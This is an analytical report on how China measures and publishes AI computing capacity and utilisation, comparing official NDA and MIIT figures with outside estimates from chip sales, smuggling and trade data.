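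Xiamen's document uses two Chinese words that both translate naturally as "utilisation". *Shiyonglü*, its term for the centre's current usage rate, is really the allocation rate. The document gives the example of a pool with 100 PFLOPS, of which customers lease 50, and puts usage at 50%. *Liyonglü*, the word for the hourly readings, refers to how heavily customers use the machines. Suppose that the leased chips in this pool are 30% busy and that 80 of the centre's 100 racks hold equipment:

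| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rack occupancy | 80 of 100 racks | 80% |
| Allocation rate ("usage" in Xiamen) | 50 of 100 PFLOPS | 50% |
| Chip utilisation of the leased part | Average load on 50 PFLOPS | 30% |
| Chip utilisation of the whole pool | 50% × 30% | 15% |

An official could describe the same centre as 80%, 50%, 30% or 15% used. Only the last figure measures how much of the pool's capacity is doing work. Xiamen's platform has to calculate it from customers' readings, giving more weight to customers that lease more capacity. If one customer leases 40 PFLOPS and keeps them 20% busy, and another leases 10 PFLOPS and keeps them 70% busy, together they use 15 PFLOPS. A simple average of 20% and 70% would give 22.5 PFLOPS, which is 50% too high.

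*China's Computing Glut Is a False Premise* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site Guancha, distinguishes five meanings of "utilisation": rack occupancy, chip utilisation, the share of installed machines that are switched on, the useful output of a training run after delays and breakdowns, and the share of capacity that brings in orders and cash. A chip can be busy without doing useful work, for example when it repeats calculations after a fault.

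### How much China's AI chips are really used

Chinese commentators often cite two estimates of actual use, 36.8% and about 30%. The first comes from CAICT. *Beware the Computing Bubble* (Keji Sishao, 2026) reported CAICT's estimate that China's AI centres supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours in 2025 and that users took up 1.4 billion. A card-hour is one AI card for one hour. Economic Daily's article on computing shortages and idle machines (November 2026) and *Making 500 AI Computing Centres Useful and Profitable* (Guo, 2026) both called the resulting 36.8% "actual utilisation". But centres also sell computing by the card-hour. If CAICT counted hours that customers paid for and left unused, its figure is closer to an allocation rate, and the chips were in use for less than 36.8% of the hours supplied.

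The estimate probably doesn't cover the whole country either. One card provides 8,760 card-hours in a year, so 3.8 billion card-hours is the output of about 434,000 cards. Even if every card were as fast as an H100, they would total about 430 EFLOPS, while MIIT's growth figure implies that the country had about 790 in mid-2025. Many Chinese cards are slower than an H100, so the estimate may cover well under half of national capacity. The missing machines could include busy clusters that companies keep for themselves, in which case the national rate would be higher.

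Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent's cloud business, arrived at 30% in a different way. The calculation, as reported by Keji Sishao, multiplies an average chip load of 50% by 60%, the share of their rated efficiency at which the chips work. Zhang called the result chip utilisation, but it is closer to the share of rated speed that the centres deliver. Utilisation measured by load alone would be 50%.

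An institute belonging to the server maker Inspur also estimated average use at about 30%. Keji Sishao went too far in presenting the Tencent, Inspur and CAICT figures as independent confirmation of one another, because Zhang's figure includes efficiency and CAICT's doesn't. Tencent also competes with many local centres for customers. Still, all three figures suggest that much of the capacity China counts is idle at any given moment.

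Utilisation varies widely around the averages. Guo put server utilisation at 60–85% in the best medium-sized centres and 25–45% in most centres that are state-owned or in the west. Economic Daily reported that the clusters of leading internet companies were running at full load. It also described a centre that raised its utilisation above 80% after the chip supplier sent engineers to tune the system, so weak demand is not the only cause of idle chips.

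### The 71.4% figure

On 20 July 2026, Xie Cun, who heads MIIT's information and communications bureau, announced a national rate of 71.4%. *China's AI Computing Capacity Reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (Lu, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report, gave this as the *shangjialü* (rack occupancy rate) of the country's computing facilities. Xinhua's English report, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), called the same number the "overall utilization rate". An English-speaking reader would probably conclude that China's machines were 71.4% busy, about twice the estimates of actual use.

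The translation has some basis in official Chinese usage. A glossary from Beijing's city government (2022) defines data-centre utilisation as racks in use divided by total racks, and gives *shangjialü* as another name for it. This definition made reasonable sense for data centres that rent racks to other companies, because an occupied rack brings in rent. It is much less informative about an AI centre, where the chips are the expensive part and a full rack can sit idle all day.

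According to Guo, large clusters with around 10,000 cards mostly have rack occupancy above 70%, but their server utilisation ranges from 25% to 40%. A centre can raise its rack occupancy by installing old servers that nobody uses, and opening a new hall lowers the rate even if demand is growing.

The 71.4% covers all computing facilities, including ordinary data centres, so it is not a rate for AI centres. It is also unrelated to the similar figure of 72%, which is the share of AI capacity that the NDA's platform monitors.

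### How officials check the data

In the 2025 survey, Shanghai relied mainly on making each company primarily liable in law for the data it filed. In the city's notice, the commission promised to trace errors and hold people to account, but it named no specific penalty for a false figure and did not mention visits to centres. It was stricter about secrecy, forbidding companies to leak or sell the survey data and warning that it would deal severely with anyone who did. This protects commercial information but also prevents customers, competitors and researchers from spotting mistakes.

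For Xiamen's automatic reports, the centre's program encrypts the day's figures, then calculates a short code from the encrypted data, the centre's account number, the time and a secret key. The platform has the same key and repeats the calculation. If the codes match, the data came from someone with the key and nobody changed them on the way. The recommended time limit for a message is five minutes, which makes it harder for an attacker to record an old report and send it again.

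These measures protect the report only after the centre has written it. If a centre with 1,000 cards enters 2,000, the program will still encrypt and sign the false number. The signature would also be weak evidence in a dispute, because the platform holds the same secret key and could have produced it. A digital signature made with a private key that only the centre holds would at least show who sent the figure.

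The platform could catch many errors by comparing fields. A centre's sold and unsold capacity should add up to the combined speed of its cards, and the customers' leased capacity should add up to the amount sold. The invented sample data in Xiamen's document would fail such a test, because 512.3 PFLOPS sold and 512.2 unsold make an allocation rate of 50%, but the rate listed is 40%. The document's error codes cover missing fields, wrong formats, failed logins and technical faults, but not figures that contradict each other. Xiamen may run such tests after accepting a report.

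Some false reports would pass even good consistency tests. A centre could add imaginary cards and list them as unsold, and all the totals would still agree. The document gives every card an identifier but does not require the manufacturer's serial number, so one real card could appear under two identifiers. Leased capacity is easier to verify because contracts record it, but a contract between two companies with the same owner may reflect no real demand. An operator could also raise chip utilisation by running a pointless program on idle machines.

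MIIT's January order requires a system for checking data quality, but China Electronics News did not describe the tests or who would carry them out. The Guangxi draft sets accuracy targets of 98% for data collection and 95% for detecting anomalies, but does not explain what the platform's data should be compared with. A system could copy 98% of a centre's readings correctly and still record the wrong capacity if the centre had supplied a false rating.

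Electricity use would be a more independent check. Shanghai's 2025 energy inspections included data centres with more than 800 standard racks and combined paperwork with site visits, according to the city's *Notice on Industrial Energy Inspections in 2025*. The *Notice on Industrial Energy Inspections in 2026* kept the same threshold. The inspectors compare energy use with legal limits and do not count chips, but their data could expose a large exaggeration. A thousand H100s in 125 servers can draw about 1.25 megawatts, so a centre that claims to have them but never draws more than 100 kilowatts either has switched most of them off or does not have them. Neither notice provides for comparing energy data with reported computing capacity.

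Economic Daily identified a related weakness in the market, which lacks trusted metering and settlement between owners. If a buyer and a seller cannot agree on how much computing a job used, a regulator would also struggle to establish the amount from the seller's readings. A meter that both sides accept would make trading easier and improve the official data.

### Who has a reason to misreport

Local governments have the clearest reason to prefer high capacity figures. In *The Country's 500 AI Computing Centres*, an essay from a business account on WeChat, Saige Dadao (2026) argued that local officials are assessed on investment, racks and PFLOPS, while companies care about card-hours, rack occupancy and the cost of running models. Saige Dadao counted 458 tenders related to AI centres in 2024 and gave the example of a county in Shandong that had planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan.

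Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, shows how a city can use these figures to promote itself. Lian (2026), writing in the national statistics bureau's newspaper, reported that Hohhot had more than 125,000 PFLOPS in total and ranked first in China on an index of green computing. The city sets aside 128 million yuan a year for the industry, including 50 million for vouchers that help customers pay for computing. A high capacity figure helps justify this spending and attract more companies, regardless of how much the machines are used.

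But a preference for high figures can lead officials to build too much rather than report falsely. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an article from an Australian security think tank, blamed competition between governments within China for speculative building and idle data centres. CAICT's report on AI computing infrastructure (November 2025) also found that load varied widely, especially at centres led by local governments or state-owned platforms. Both findings are consistent with accurate capacity reports, because a city can meet its target by buying chips that nobody needs.

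There seems to be no public case of a Chinese centre falsifying its report to a national platform. This is weak evidence that the reports are accurate, because the survey data are confidential and neither MIIT nor the NDA appears to have published an audit. The known problems are subtler reporting choices, such as giving the top of a range, leaving out the number format or calling leased capacity "usage". These choices can raise a figure considerably even when everyone follows the instructions.

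Operators have reasons to overstate some figures and to understate or withhold others. The 2023 rule requires tougher scrutiny of new projects where average rack occupancy is below 50%, so a company that wants to expand has a reason to report fuller racks. Construction subsidies can also reward a high stated capacity. A centre close to 800 racks, however, could avoid an energy inspection by reporting slightly fewer. A company that had obtained Nvidia chips in breach of American export controls would have a strong reason to leave them out or misdescribe them. Centres in Xiamen also have a commercial reason to withhold data, because they have to hand over their customers' names and contract prices, which would be valuable to rivals.

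If local state-owned centres tend to overstate their capacity and private companies tend to leave machines out, the errors could roughly cancel in the national total but still give a badly wrong picture of who owns the computing. Inspectors could estimate the size of each error by visiting a random sample of centres, counting chips and reading serial numbers.

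## How a national total and a platform's share are calculated

To calculate a national total, officials multiply the number of chips of each type by the rated speed of one chip, then add the results:

national total = (number of type A chips × rated speed of A) + (number of type B chips × rated speed of B) + …

The formula also works for a single machine. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025) gave the speed of Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD as 300 PFLOPS. The machine has 384 Ascend 910C chips, so each contributes about 0.78 PFLOPS. A country with 1,000 of these machines and no other AI chips would have 300 EFLOPS.

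China does not publish the figures behind its national total, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. The closest public figure is a count of large sites. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reported that 52 facilities each had more than 10,000 AI chips, or more than 520,000 in total. That many chips could supply the whole June 2026 total of 2,185 EFLOPS only if each were more than four times as fast as an H100, so most of the total must come from chips beyond that minimum.

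### How counting rules change the total

Suppose a country has 70,000 AI chips of three types:

| Type | Number | FP16 speed of one chip (PFLOPS) | FP32 speed of one chip (PFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New imported | 10,000 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Domestic | 20,000 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| Old imported | 40,000 | 0.1 | 0.015 |

In FP16 the total is 10,000 + 6,000 + 4,000 = 20,000 PFLOPS, or 20 EFLOPS. Other ways of counting the same chips give very different answers:

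| Counting rule | Total (PFLOPS) |
|---|---|
| FP16, all chips | 20,000 |
| FP16, with sparsity on the new imported chips | 30,000 |
| FP32, all chips | 2,800 |
| FP16, at 60% of rated speed | 12,000 |
| FP16, without the old chips | 16,000 |
| FP16, without 4,000 domestic chips that have no power yet | 18,800 |
| FP16, with a centre of 5,000 domestic chips counted twice | 21,500 |

The number format matters most, and it also changes which chips seem important. The new imported chips supply half of the FP16 total but only a quarter of the FP32 total, while the domestic chips supply more than half of the FP32 total. There is no fixed rate for converting a country's FP32 total into FP16, because the rate depends on the mix of chips, which changes every year.

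The 60% in the table is the Tencent manager's estimate of how efficiently busy chips work. A total based on sustained speed would be more realistic, but that speed has to be measured separately for each kind of program. Governments can get the rated speed from a data sheet alone, which is probably why they use it.

Even sustained speed is a rate, like a generator's power in kilowatts. The amount of computing customers use also depends on time, like energy in kilowatt-hours. The Chinese computing company DataCanvas sells a unit of this kind, equal to 312 trillion operations per second for one hour. Its chairman, Fang Lei, told the China Securities Journal that most customers other than developers of foundation models rarely use more than 20% of their GPU capacity in a single business application. He compared them to people who rent a car for a month and drive it for two or three days. A national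 total counts all of this capacity, including the part that goes unused.

Old chips distort a count of chips more than a measure of capacity. In the example, they make up 57% of the chips but 20% of the FP16 total. But they can stay in the total for years if nobody removes them from the register when newer chips take over their work.

It is harder to tell whether the total includes chips that are installed but not running. According to *China Has Built About 1.59 Million PFLOPS of Intelligent Computing* (Zhao, 2026), the National Data Administration's annual report for 2025 gives the number of racks "in use" but says only that AI capacity "reached" a certain level. The total could therefore include finished clusters that don't yet have electricity or customers.

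The total capacity of two overlapping platforms is the sum of their capacities minus the capacity that belongs to both, which avoids double counting. The 250,000 GPU cards that TMTPost reported for the National Supercomputing Internet would provide 75 EFLOPS at an average of 0.3 PFLOPS each. Any cards whose capacity was already reported to the NDA's platform before the service joined it should be counted only once.

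The total also depends on the territory and the machines it covers. CAICT's estimate of 135 EFLOPS for 2020 excludes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, and its general-purpose part counts only servers, not personal computers or phones. Recent announcements give a total and sometimes a number format, but do not define the scope.

### The official figures since 2025

Two agencies publish national totals for AI capacity. The NDA states them in PFLOPS, rounded to the nearest 10,000, while MIIT uses EFLOPS. In a common unit, their figures are:

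| End of | AI capacity (EFLOPS) | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | MIIT (calculated from later growth) |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | NDA |
| March 2026 | 1,880 | NDA |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | NDA |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | MIIT |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | MIIT |

The June 2025 figure agrees with the 177% growth to June 2026 that Xinhua reported, since 788 increased by 177% is 2,183. The December figure is from the NDA's annual report. CGTN (2026), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, attributed the March figure only to "official data", but the same report covered an event where the NDA's head spoke and gave the capacity of the NDA's platform.

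Xie Cun of MIIT announced the newest total, for September, on 20 October and reported growth of 146% over the year (Zhou and Zhao, 2026, *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2,592 EFLOPS*). Yicai's *MIIT: China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2,592 EFLOPS at the End of September* (2026) shows that MIIT was still using this total in late November. The reports of the September total and the 2030 target do not give a number format, but it is presumably FP16, as for the June total.

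MIIT's target for 2030 requires much slower percentage growth than China has had recently. Getting from 2,592 to 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030 takes growth of about 37% a year. Between June and September 2026, China added 407 EFLOPS, or about 136 a month. If it kept adding that much, it would have about 9,500 EFLOPS at the end of 2030, just short of the target. Meeting the target therefore requires construction to continue at roughly the present pace. Replacing worn-out chips would make this harder, because chips that only replace old capacity don't raise the total.

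### Why the figure of 90 EFLOPS for 2024 is not comparable

China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) reported that China had 280 EFLOPS of total computing capacity at the end of 2024, including 90 EFLOPS of AI computing. An increase from 90 EFLOPS to the 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 would mean that AI capacity grew almost eighteenfold in a year.

Most of this growth comes from the change of number format. The NDA's *Digital China Development Report (2024)* gives the 280 EFLOPS in FP32. The 90 EFLOPS are part of that total, so they are presumably in FP32 too, whereas the 1,590 are in FP16. Data on racks also make eighteenfold growth implausible. The number of standard racks in use in China grew by about half, from more than 9 million at the end of 2024 to more than 13.7 million a year later. New AI racks hold far more computing capacity than old ones, but hardly enough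 to explain the gap between the two growth rates.

Converting the 90 EFLOPS into FP16 would require knowing the mix of chips. An H100 is almost 15 times as fast in FP16 as in FP32, so if all the chips had been H100s, the 2024 figure would be about 1,330 EFLOPS in FP16, far above the 788 that MIIT reported for the following June. Unless capacity shrank in those six months or the two figures differ in scope, the conversion rate must have been below 8.8 (788 divided by 90). This gives an upper limit for 2024 but no usable estimate, so the FP16 series has to start in 2025.

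The old format, FP32, also makes China's earlier target look very easy to meet. According to China Daily, the country aimed for 300 EFLOPS of total computing by 2025, with AI making up 35%, or 105 EFLOPS. The reported 1,590 EFLOPS is about 15 times that amount, but this does not show that China beat the target by that factor, because a proper comparison requires the 2025 total in FP32.

### Whether the NDA and MIIT use the same count

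For 2024 the two agencies used the same figure, 280 EFLOPS, which a footnote in the NDA's report credits jointly to the National Development and Reform Commission, MIIT and the NDA. The same three bodies ordered the national survey of March 2025. In August 2025, Liu Liehong, the head of the NDA, put AI capacity at 780,000 PFLOPS (780 EFLOPS), according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). He was probably rounding down MIIT's figure of 788 EFLOPS.

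The figures for summer 2026 are less consistent. The NDA's July total is 265 EFLOPS higher than MIIT's June total, but MIIT's September total, two months later, is only 142 EFLOPS higher than the NDA's. If capacity had grown evenly between MIIT's two totals, it would have been about 2,320 EFLOPS at the end of July, and the NDA's figure is almost 6% higher.

Several very large clusters may have opened in July. The NDA may also include machines that MIIT leaves out, or count a cluster as soon as it is built while MIIT waits until it is in operation. The spring figures give some support to the idea that the agencies count differently. If the NDA's March total were also 6% too high by MIIT's standard, China would have added about 400 EFLOPS between March and June, almost exactly as much as between June and September. But construction rarely proceeds so evenly, and neither agency has published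 a definition that would show whether their counts differ.

A 6% gap hardly affects a comparison with 2025, because the total has more than doubled since then. It matters more for a platform's share, which it can change by three or four percentage points.

### The 72% figure and the later fall

The platform share is the capacity that reports to a platform divided by the national total:

platform share = connected capacity ÷ national total

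The national total and the platform's connected capacity should use the same number format, date and definition of a centre. The March 2026 figures come closest to meeting these conditions. CGTN reported a national total of 1.88 million PFLOPS in FP16, of which the NDA's platform had connected 1.37 million, or "about 72%". Dividing the published numbers gives 72.9%, which normally rounds to 73%.

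Rounding is enough to explain the discrepancy. A published figure of 1.37 million can mean anything from 1.365 to 1.375 million, and 1.88 million can mean anything from 1.875 to 1.885 million. The true share could therefore be between 72.4% and 73.3%, and 72.4% rounds to 72%.

By late August the platform was monitoring 1.45 million PFLOPS, but the share had fallen. The size of the fall depends on the national total used:

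| Connected capacity (million PFLOPS) | National total (million PFLOPS) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.37, March | 1.88, NDA, March | 73% |
| 1.45, August | 2.185, MIIT, June | 66% |
| 1.45, August | 2.45, NDA, July | 59% |
| 1.45, August | 2.592, MIIT, September | 56% |

The best of the later estimates is 59%, because the monitored capacity and the national total both come from one statement by an NDA official, which *China's Total Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS by the End of July* (Gao and Xiang, 2026) reported on 29 August. The official did not give a percentage. The total is for the end of July, while the monitored capacity seems to be the latest figure at the time of the speech, so the share on the day of the speech may have been slightly lower. The 66% estimate combines figures from two agencies and two dates. The 56% estimate assumes that the platform connected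 no new capacity in September, which is unlikely.

The fall is well established. If 1.45 million PFLOPS were 73% of the country's capacity, the total would be about 1.99 million. MIIT's total was already higher than that at the end of June, and the NDA's was much higher at the end of July. Differences in how the agencies count could explain some of the fall but probably not all of it.

Between March and the summer, the platform's capacity grew by 0.08 million PFLOPS, or 6%. The national total grew by about 0.3 million PFLOPS by June on MIIT's figures and by 0.57 million by July on the NDA's. On the NDA's figures, the platform's increase was 14% of the national increase. Capacity outside the platform almost doubled, from 0.51 million to 1 million PFLOPS. To keep its March share, the platform would have had to connect about 0.42 million PFLOPS, five times as much as it added.

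A delay between opening a centre and connecting it would produce this pattern, and the share would recover once construction slowed. Rapid growth in clusters that technology companies build for themselves and do not connect would have the same effect. The NDA could also have started counting machines that it left out of its national total in March. A breakdown of the unmonitored capacity by owner and opening date would distinguish these explanations, but the NDA has not published one.

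The NDA must have another source for the 1 million PFLOPS that its platform does not monitor, such as surveys, reports from local governments or MIIT's data. The share therefore divides current readings by a total based partly on less direct information. If the NDA counted only the capacity its platform monitors, the share would always be 100% and would be useless as a measure of coverage.

### Where the unmonitored machines are

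The 72% is easy to confuse with another figure in CGTN's report, that more than 80% of AI capacity was in the eight hubs. That figure describes where machines are, and a machine in a hub may or may not report to the platform.

Still, the two percentages can be used to calculate a minimum for the unmonitored capacity in the main computing areas. In July, more than 85% of the national total was in the eight hubs and three new zones for coordinating computing with electricity supply, according to Gao and Xiang. That is at least 2.08 million PFLOPS, while the platform monitored only 1.45 million in the whole country. So even if every monitored machine was in these areas, at least 0.63 million PFLOPS there went unmonitored, or about 30% of their capacity. The unmonitored amount is probably larger, because the platform also covers some centres elsewhere.

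At least 63% of the missing capacity is in the areas where the government most wants computing centres, so remote provinces cannot account for most of it. One likely reason this capacity is missing is that the platform is built around the ten data-centre clusters inside the hubs. A hub can be a whole region, such as Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei, so a company can build inside a hub but outside its cluster.

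The same calculation for March gives a minimum of 0.13 million unmonitored PFLOPS in the eight hubs. The increase since then is partly due to the three added zones, so it does not measure how far monitoring fell behind in the hubs themselves. For the same reason, the rise from 80% to 85% is weak evidence that computing became more concentrated. Zhao's report also gives a figure of 80%, but as the hubs' minimum share of all new computing capacity in 2025. That share was at least 60% in 2024, according to the NDA's report for that year. Both figures are shares of one year's additions, while the total also includes everything companies built earlier.

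### What "nationwide monitoring" covers

In September 2026, two weeks after the NDA's statement, MIIT announced that China had achieved integrated monitoring of computing nationwide. This does not contradict the 59% share, because MIIT was describing its own China Computing Power Platform and counting provinces. All 31 provinces had connected to the platform, but the percentage of capacity connected is unknown.

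Suppose a province has ten centres of 1,000 PFLOPS each, and its provincial platform receives data from four of them. When that platform connects to the national one, the province counts as covered, but the national platform receives data on only 40% of the province's capacity. If all 31 provinces were like this, MIIT could truthfully announce nationwide monitoring even though the platform's share was only 40%.

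MIIT's platform may well cover a higher share of national capacity than the NDA's, since it does not depend on hub boundaries. But MIIT has not published the platform's connected capacity in PFLOPS, so its share of MIIT's national total cannot be calculated. The number of monitoring records, in the billions, cannot be used instead, because one centre that reports every minute produces more records than many centres that report once a day.

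### How much the platforms can schedule

The NDA's platform can schedule jobs on a much smaller share of China's computing power than it monitors. At the end of 2025 it was monitoring 1,129 computing facilities and could schedule jobs on machines with 110,000 PFLOPS, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). This was about 7% of the country's 1.59 million PFLOPS at the time. Three months later, the platform was receiving data on about 73% of the country's PFLOPS.

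The 7% may be out of date. More than 20 scheduling bodies have joined the platform since, and its schedulable capacity could have grown a great deal without any change in its monitored capacity. But schedulable capacity would have had to grow from 110,000 to more than 600,000 PFLOPS in seven months to reach even a quarter of the July total. The NDA said in August that scheduling was improving but gave no new figure.

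The 117 EFLOPS connected to MIIT's national interconnection node in December 2025 were also about 7% of the national total. Adding the two shares to get 14% would be wrong, because some machines may be included in both and the node's figure can include machines not yet available for outside jobs.

Local figures for schedulable capacity are even harder to interpret. Wang Mingming reported in the national statistics bureau's newspaper that the eastern port city of Qingdao had about 8,283 PFLOPS of computing in total, while its platform could schedule more than 33,000 PFLOPS. Dividing the second figure by the first would give a platform share of about 400%. The platform may be able to send jobs to centres in other cities, in which case its figure includes machines outside Qingdao. The two figures could also be in different number formats. In either case, the result is not the platform's share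 of the city's own capacity.

If Qingdao's platform counts machines elsewhere, adding up city platforms would greatly exaggerate how much compute the country can schedule. A centre in Inner Mongolia that accepts jobs from five cities could appear in five local totals, although each of its chips can run only one full-size job at a time. Qingdao's 33,000 PFLOPS equal 30% of the NDA's national figure for the end of 2025, and Chongqing's final plan sets a target of 100,000 PFLOPS by 2027, almost as much as that national figure.

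The word "schedulable" also covers different degrees of commitment. People's Posts and Telecommunications News reported in 2025 that a scheduling platform run by INESA, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had connected 15 providers and made more than 18,000 PFLOPS available for "collaboration and negotiations". Customers who still have to negotiate with a provider cannot count on getting the machines. Machines that an owner has reserved for the platform are a much firmer commitment, but the same total can include both.

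He Baohong of CAICT said in China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) that government policy had moved from building facilities to whether computing resources can be perceived, scheduled and finally used. Dividing the latest published capacities for the NDA's platform by the national totals gives a share of about 59% for capacity that can be perceived, in summer 2026, and about 7% for capacity that can be scheduled, at the end of 2025. Neither the NDA nor MIIT appears to have published a national figure for capacity in use, meaning the capacity that outside users' jobs occupy. The reported figures for MIIT's computing supermarket are 2,000 products and more than 300 AI models. These cannot be converted into a share of the country's capacity, because a product can be an hour on one chip or a year on a whole cluster.

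## How outsiders estimate a country's capacity

Outsiders cannot inspect the data behind China's national total, so they estimate it from public evidence such as company announcements, chip makers' accounts, customs records and satellite images. Epoch AI's estimates alone have put China's share of the world's AI compute at about 5%, 10% and 15%. These figures differ partly because they were made at different times. World capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so a count can be a third higher than one made three months earlier even if both are right. Most of the remaining difference comes from what each method counts.

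### From the Top500 to a list of AI clusters

The oldest method is to add up each country's machines on the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that began in 1993. Owners time their machines on LINPACK, a program that solves linear equations, and submit the result. LINPACK uses 64-bit numbers, while AI programs mostly use 16 bits or fewer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* compares Microsoft's Eagle with Japan's Fugaku. Eagle is only about 27% faster on LINPACK but almost seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, because Fugaku has no GPUs.

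The Top500 also has large gaps because owners don't have to take part. To run LINPACK, a cloud company has to take a cluster away from paying work. Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions, so the list no longer tracks China.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* compiles its own list of systems. The list draws on Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer", run for each 12-day period from 2019 to early 2025 and then country by country. A language model extracted the names and chip counts of possible systems, and people checked each one. The list also includes GPU machines from the Top500. The paper multiplies each system's chip count by the chips' rated speed and assigns the result to the country where the system is located. The United States had about 75% of the listed performance and China about 15%.

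The list covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so its country shares are right only if coverage is similar everywhere. Suppose the list includes 20% of American capacity, 10% of Chinese capacity and 15% of everyone else's. China's true share would then be about 25%. If the American and Chinese coverage rates were swapped, it would be about 8%.

The evidence on Chinese coverage is mixed. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's cluster data and marked the Chinese figures as lower bounds because of limited coverage and general secrecy. But the Chinese systems on the 2025 list total 190 EFLOPS, 24% of the 788 EFLOPS that MIIT reported for June 2025. If MIIT's total is about right, the list covers China at least as well as the rest of the world.

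To be listed, a system must also have had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it opened. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new centre needed the equivalent of roughly 2,000 H100s. A county AI centre with 1,000 PFLOPS in FP16 would be too small. For the United States, the list misses many of Google's own chips because Google publishes little about where it uses them.

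### Following chips from sale to owner

Another approach starts with chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines chip volumes, revenue and prices from companies' earnings reports, analysts and the press. For instance, if a company earned $30 billion from a chip with an average price of $30,000, it sold about a million of them. Epoch then converts the chip counts into H100-equivalents.

The second step is to work out who bought the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides them among large American companies and a single category for Chinese customers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and data on large data centres. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so Epoch runs the calculation many times with different plausible values and publishes the median. For Google's own chips, the median is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5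 million.

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, less than any one of the top American cloud and internet companies. By Epoch's figures, Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world total, which implies about 20 million worldwide and just over 1 million for Chinese companies.

This method covers private clusters that nobody has announced, which is a big advantage over a list. But it measures deliveries rather than working machines. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and Epoch AI notes that installation can take weeks or months more. Huawei is also the only Chinese chip maker in the data, and the 5% excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch now shows separately.

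Rated speed is a particularly poor measure of Nvidia's H20, a chip that is common in China. Nvidia designed it to comply with American export controls, so it has only 15% of the H100's rated speed but a lot of memory bandwidth, which matters for inference. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. It considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference. If each H20 counted as one H100 for that purpose, China's total in the ownership data would more than double. Epoch AI has since published an index for inference that includes memory and communication between chips, described on its *AI chips* page. China's official totals also use rated speed, so they have the same weakness.

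### Estimating the smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling into China in two ways. The first calculation adds up the chips that, according to indictments and press investigations, were diverted from legal supply chains. The total is almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine-tenths of it from two large cases. The analysts reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells.

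The first calculation gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and the second gives about 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumed that investigators find about a quarter of all smuggling. It based this partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to the chip trade.

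ChinaTalk's estimate for smuggled chips is 452,000, well inside Epoch's range. Both estimates draw on the same earlier model by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. But even Epoch's low figure is more than a quarter of the Chinese total in the ownership data, so a count that leaves out smuggled chips is clearly too low.

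### Tracing chips through customs records

Customs records show where chips go, regardless of who owns them. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, which gives analysts a common starting point (He Yingchen, 2026, *US Alone Holds Over 70% of Global AI Computing Power*). From there, they can follow shipments between countries. Chips that China both makes and uses never cross a border, so Epoch adds estimates of domestic production.

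Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, which lists a November 2026 update of this database, gives the United States 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 and China about 10%. According to He Yingchen, the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips but 10% of the compute, so the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

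The main difficulty with trade data is that customs forms record goods and prices but seldom the exact chip, so an analyst has to separate AI servers from ordinary ones and estimate how many chips a shipment contains. Servers can also pass through several countries, and the records of two trading partners may disagree. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. An analyst who used only the Malaysian records would miss most of this trade.

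Chinese import records may capture some smuggled chips, because selling them is legal inside China and an importer has less reason to hide them from Chinese customs than an exporter has to hide them from the United States. This would help explain why China's share is 10% in this estimate but 5% in the ownership data. Adding Epoch's 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to the ownership figure gives about 1.7 million, or between 8% and 9% of the world total. Other Chinese chip makers and the later date of this estimate could account for the rest of the gap.

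### Counting cloud regions

The OECD's 2025 method counts the cloud regions in each country instead of estimating the number of chips. A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area that a provider offers to customers as a single location. Researchers choose the main public cloud providers, list their regions in each country, and check the providers' documentation to see which regions offer AI chips and which chip models they offer. The count can be split by provider and by type of chip.

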